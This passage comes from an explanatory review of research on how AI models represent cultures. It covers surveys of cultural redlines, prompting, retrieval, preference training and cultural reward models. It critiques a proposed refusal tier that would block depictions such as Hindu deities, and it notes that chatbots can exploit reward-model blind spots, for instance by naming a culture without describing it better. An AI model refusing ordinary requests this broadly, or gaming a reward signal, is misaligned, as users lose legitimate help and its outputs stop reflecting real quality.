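| United Arab Emirates | 42 | 33 | 25 | Pyramids and Egyptian monuments |
| United States | 32 | 35 | 33 | Spiritual and historical matters |

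Van Liemt and colleagues' respondents were divided on whether some areas of culture should stay out of AI's reach, so the figures don't support the "significant global consensus" the researchers see in favour. With each respondent counted equally, about 34 per cent said yes, 38 per cent said no and the rest weren't sure. No country had a majority for yes, and Cameroon, which came closest, had only 56 respondents.

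The people who said yes also named very different subjects. Religion came up everywhere, and Europeans and Brazilians often named music and art, but the paper doesn't report how many people named each one. So the Nigerian figure doesn't mean that a third of Nigerians want AI to avoid prayers.

In several of the examples, respondents objected only to how a model might show something. The Brazilian respondent disliked commercialised samba, and the Indian one disliked stereotypes. A better model could satisfy both without leaving anything out. Respondents also saw inaccurate information as the main threat to how AI represents culture. Some redlines may therefore reflect distrust of current models and could shift if the models improved.

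### Which identities are sensitive?

Survey respondents also said how sensitive it would be for AI to depict each of the 19 identities, such as religion, caste and occupation. Among the people who had chosen an identity as important to their culture, Van Liemt and colleagues calculated the share who also considered it sensitive, which they called the "agreement rate". The rate was 66 per cent for religion or tradition (1,790 of 2,729 people) and 42 per cent for the area where a person lives.

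Military or veteran status had the highest rate, at 75 per cent, but only 51 people in all 13 countries had chosen it, and 38 of them called it sensitive. With so few people, the true rate could easily be 12 percentage points higher or lower, so its lead over religion could be due to chance. The paper describes military status as "almost universally" sensitive to those who find it important, although a quarter of the 51 did not call it sensitive.

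The rate also leaves out everyone who didn't choose the identity. Caste scored 65 per cent among the 215 people who chose it, but this doesn't show what the other 96 per cent of respondents think about AI depicting caste. At least one row of the table must be wrong. The table lists only 36 people who chose gender, none of whom found it sensitive, but elsewhere the paper reports that 7 per cent of respondents chose gender, which would be about 390 people.

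### Two tiers and regional settings

Van Liemt and colleagues propose sorting sensitive religious content into two tiers. Models would not generate anything in the first tier, which includes sacred rituals, specific prayers and depictions of the divine that people said should never be represented. The second tier covers religious artefacts that cause harm when they are distorted. Models could generate these only if they could guarantee high historical and theological accuracy, perhaps by consulting authoritative sources.

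The first tier would suit some religions much better than others. Images of gods are an ordinary part of Hindu worship, and one prompt in the CulturalFrames guidelines asked for people offering flowers to a statue of Saraswati. A model that refused to draw her would fail the people whose expectations it was supposed to respect. No current model can guarantee accuracy, so a developer who took the second tier's rule literally would have to block nearly everything in that tier.

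The researchers also suggest "cultural configuration files", which would make a model more or less likely to refuse a request depending on the user's region. But a user's location is a poor guide to the culture they are asking about. A Nigerian student in Toronto who asked about Yoruba prayers would get Canada's settings.

They recommend a lower temperature for questions about religion in places where religion matters most, to prevent false statements. But if a model's most likely answer is wrong, a lower temperature will make it give that answer more consistently.

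### Should models match what people expect?

The main argument for matching expectations is that a community should have a say in how others picture it, especially when one model writes for millions of readers who will never visit. A practical argument is that people need text that works in their own setting. A family in Odisha planning a wedding menu, for example, can't use suggestions for dishes that nobody there would serve. Readers who notice a false detail may plausibly also trust the rest less, but the Indian story study did not measure trust, only how relatable the stories were.

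However, popular answers can be stereotypes, like the French respondent's list of bread, berets and moustaches. Van Liemt and colleagues themselves warn that national averages can erase minority groups and create new stereotypes based on data. Outsiders also often need to be told things that residents find too obvious to mention.

People's expectations can also conflict with other values. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) turned answers to a values survey into training examples for language models. When a respondent thought men should have more right to jobs than women, the examples defended that view. The conflict is sharpest when a model gives advice, because a model that describes a country can report that many people there hold a view without endorsing it.

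Suppose a teacher in Canada asks for 300 words about Japan for ten-year-olds. A text that exactly matched the proportions in the Japanese survey answers would devote 168 words to buildings and places, 36 to customs and 15 to food. The pupils would read a lot about temples but little about what Japanese children eat. They might never learn that people take off their shoes at the door, because few Japanese respondents would think to mention it.

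The survey answers could still improve the text. One respondent named visits to family graves and the Buddhist festivals of Obon and Higan, which a foreign writer might pass over in favour of sushi and sumo. But the survey would be little help in deciding whether to mention the Ainu, the indigenous people of northern Japan. They are so few that a random sample of 320 people would probably include none.

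If a teacher in Osaka made the same request for Japanese pupils, the text could leave out the shoes and say more about the Ainu or regional differences. Native expectations are therefore a good check on whether a text is true to life and what it has missed, but a poor guide to how much space each subject should get, because that depends on who will read it and why.

### Should a minority's redline bind everyone?

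A national survey can understate the importance of a redline. Suppose 3 per cent of a country's people perform a certain ritual and nearly all of them want it kept private. Only about 3 per cent of the country would object to a model depicting it, so a majority vote would overrule almost everyone with a stake in the matter.

Giving every respondent a veto wouldn't work, though. The examples in the table alone would rule out religion, language and all pictures of people. Some redlines would also suppress history that others want remembered. Respondents in the United States named slavery, and respondents in Germany named Hitler. A school text on twentieth-century Germany would be seriously incomplete without Hitler, and descendants of enslaved people may well want slavery described in full.

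A fairer rule would consider who is objecting and what they object to. A model can mention that a ritual exists, explain its meaning, recite its words or invent a picture of it. People who pour libations to their ancestors might accept an explanation of the practice but object to a made-up libation. Respecting that objection would deprive other users of very little. Banning any mention of libations would deprive them of much more and would need a stronger reason, particularly if some practitioners write openly about the practice.

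The survey can't settle such cases, because everyone who took it was answering about "aspects of your culture" in general. Researchers would have to ask the people who practise a ritual about specific uses of it, and report how much those people disagree.

### Telling the model about the culture

The cheapest remedy is to put the cultural context in the prompt. Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, had GPT-4.5 translate five emails from an American employee to a supervisor into Japanese. They tried three prompts:

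| Prompt | How the translations used names |
|---|---|
| "Translate this" | First names, with a polite suffix such as *-san* |
| The reader is a Japanese supervisor, so follow Japanese norms | Family names, with a polite suffix |
| The same, plus rules of Japanese business etiquette | Supervisor's family name and job title, sender's full name |

The third prompt mentioned job titles and full names, so that result mainly shows that the model can follow instructions. The second prompt's result is more informative because that prompt gave no rule about names. The model already had the relevant knowledge and a reminder was enough for it to be used, which fits the finding that models often have more knowledge than their stories reflect. The more detailed prompts also led to humbler apologies, but they did not consistently make the emails less direct.

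Fifty native Japanese speakers also rated the tone of the translations. Tenzer and colleagues conclude that tailored prompts can improve cultural fit, though five emails are a small sample to generalize from.

Just naming a country may do much less. Agarwal and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, where the user was from and gave it 900 dilemmas, such as whether to award bonuses equally or on merit. GPT-5 Mini scored the answers on nine cultural dimensions, and the researchers compared these scores with those from an earlier study of managers in each country. Naming the country reduced the error by 1.4 to 6.3 per cent, which was not statistically significant. However, naming a country did help other models in the values surveys covered earlier.

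Developers can also use steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it writes. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o judged steered texts to be more faithful to the culture than texts from prompts that named it, in every language tested except Turkish. Native readers might judge them differently.

### Looking up local sources

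Retrieval means searching a database or the web and adding the results to the prompt. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* is the best test of it because native raters, nine from each culture, judged the stories that Google's Gemini wrote. Neither a cultural database nor a web search made a significant difference to their ratings.

The web search did help with factual questions. The model chose Real Madrid as the most popular sports team in Ethiopia without search, and the local club Ethiopian Coffee with it. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about Ethiopia rose from 60 to 74 per cent. But searching also made it more likely to guess a person's nationality from a stereotype.

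Gemini sometimes summarised what a story could include instead of telling one, and raters marked these replies down. Better software might avoid this, so the result doesn't rule out that retrieval could improve stories.

*CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) asked native speakers whether they knew the answers to questions about their culture without looking them up, then searched Google for the same questions. GPT-4o scored each question's top ten pages out of 10, and the researchers kept the highest score. The table shows the averages for China.

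| Type of question | Questions native speakers could answer | Best web page |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday common sense | 100% | 2.9 |
| Social norms | 96% | 2.7 |
| Language and proverbs | 56% | 6.5 |

Web pages were least useful for the things people in China find most obvious. The Arab results were similar, while in Japan the pages scored poorly on every type of question. Retrieval therefore seems better suited to festivals and proverbs than to the unstated habits that make a story seem true to life.

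The retrieval system in *CORAL* (2026) changes its query or searches sources in another language when the first results don't fit, and this raised accuracy on cultural questions. *MSQA* (2026), however, found only limited and uneven gains from retrieval on less common cultural facts. Both tested answers to questions, so neither shows whether native readers would find a longer text more authentic.

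### Learning from native speakers' preferences

Developers can also train a model on native speakers' judgements. Guo and colleagues collected 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, and native speakers rated answers from nine models. The researchers then trained smaller models to make the best answer to each question more probable and the worst less probable.

The table shows average scores out of 10 on questions about Japan. It also includes versions that other researchers had trained further on Japanese text.

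| Model | Original | With native preferences | With more Japanese text | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.63 | 3.11 | 5.69 | 6.01 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.09 | 5.28 | 6.51 | 6.61 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.34 | 2.35 | 3.41 | 3.81 |

Training on native preferences helped a little, but additional Japanese text helped far more. That makes sense, because preferences can teach a model which of its possible answers to give but can't supply much of the knowledge it lacks, and these small models seem to have lacked a lot. A larger model that has the knowledge but fails to apply it might benefit more from preferences.

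Only GPT-4o measured these gains. In a separate check, its scores correlated at 0.93 with native speakers' ratings. That is unusually high, perhaps because GPT-4o could compare each answer with one written by a person. Most of the preferences also came from just nine annotators, including only two for the entire Arab world.

Agarwal and colleagues used the survey answers of 100 people from each of 20 countries to generate about 500,000 training examples, each with a dilemma, a reply that fitted the person's values and one that didn't. They trained a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries. In India, Brazil and Japan, 104 native judges compared replies from their country's version with the original model's, without knowing which was which, and chose the one more typical of values in their country.

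The judges rated the trained model's reply as more typical 66 per cent of the time overall, 72 per cent in India and 71 per cent in Japan. The 58 per cent in Brazil was not significantly better than chance. These figures probably overstate the usual benefit, because the researchers picked the 36 prompts on which an autorater had found the largest differences between the two models. The judges did not say which reply they would rather receive.

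The training moved the models towards local values, but the country versions were far too similar to each other, preserving only about 18 per cent of the real variation between countries.

### Reward models for cultural fit

People can't rate every answer a chatbot produces during training, so developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people would prefer. The reward model scores each answer, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to get higher scores. The chatbot can therefore pick up the reward model's blind spots, as with autoraters.

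*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a reward model could predict which of two answers people in seven countries, including Chile, Mexico and South Africa, had preferred. A general-purpose model was right 59 per cent of the time, against 50 for guessing. Training it on each country's preferences raised this to 62 per cent, and the researchers' own method raised it to 63.

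Training only on cases where a country's people disagreed with the general model lowered accuracy to 47 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The model had learned what set each country apart but too little of what its people share with everyone else. A description of a culture that mentions only its differences has a similar flaw.

Oh and colleagues avoid this partly by giving less weight to the strongest disagreements. If the general model scores the answer that local people rejected *d* points above the one they preferred, the example gets a weight of e^(−*d*/β), where β is a setting the researchers choose. With β at 1, a gap of two points reduces the weight to 0.14. They reason that large disagreements are more likely to be errors or extreme views. But a deeply held redline could also produce a large disagreement, so the method could give too little weight to the objections that matter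 most to a minority.

Reward models may also respond to the wrong features of a text. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) edited answers about Arab, Chinese and Spanish culture. Some edits changed the central cultural detail, while others only rephrased the answer, switched its language or removed the name of the culture. The best reward models reacted mostly to the changed detail, but weaker ones reacted more to the superficial edits. A chatbot trained with a weak reward model could learn to name the culture more often without describing it better.

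Chang and Chen's image scorer chose the picture that native raters preferred 83 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4o. But they had removed pairs with similar ratings, and they did not test whether training on the scores improves pictures. *CRISP* (2026) describes a reward model for social norms that picks appropriate replies better than general reward models, but it was trained on an automatic evaluator's scores instead of native raters' preferences.

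Retrieval may improve automatic evaluation even if it doesn't improve the text a model writes. In *Retrieval-Enhanced Cultural Evaluation for Social Media Translation Training* (2026), an automatic judge's rank correlation with human ratings of translations rose from 0.58 to 0.66 when it could look up cultural information.

### Asking the user

None of these remedies can show whether the text about Japan is for pupils in Canada or in Osaka, but a question to the user could. The 13-country survey included a related question about whether AI should add a disclaimer, offer several versions for the user to choose from, or decline when it is unsure how to depict part of a culture. Van Liemt and colleagues don't report the answers.

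Asking users works best for things they know. The Canadian teacher can give the pupils' ages and the subject of the lesson, but she can't choose between two accounts of Obon if she has never heard of it. Users from the culture won't think to list everything they take for granted, so the model still needs local knowledge from another source.

None of the studies discussed here measured the effect of asking such a question. Researchers could have a model write the school text both with and without asking first. Japanese readers could then check both versions for mistakes, and Canadian pupils could answer questions about what they learned.
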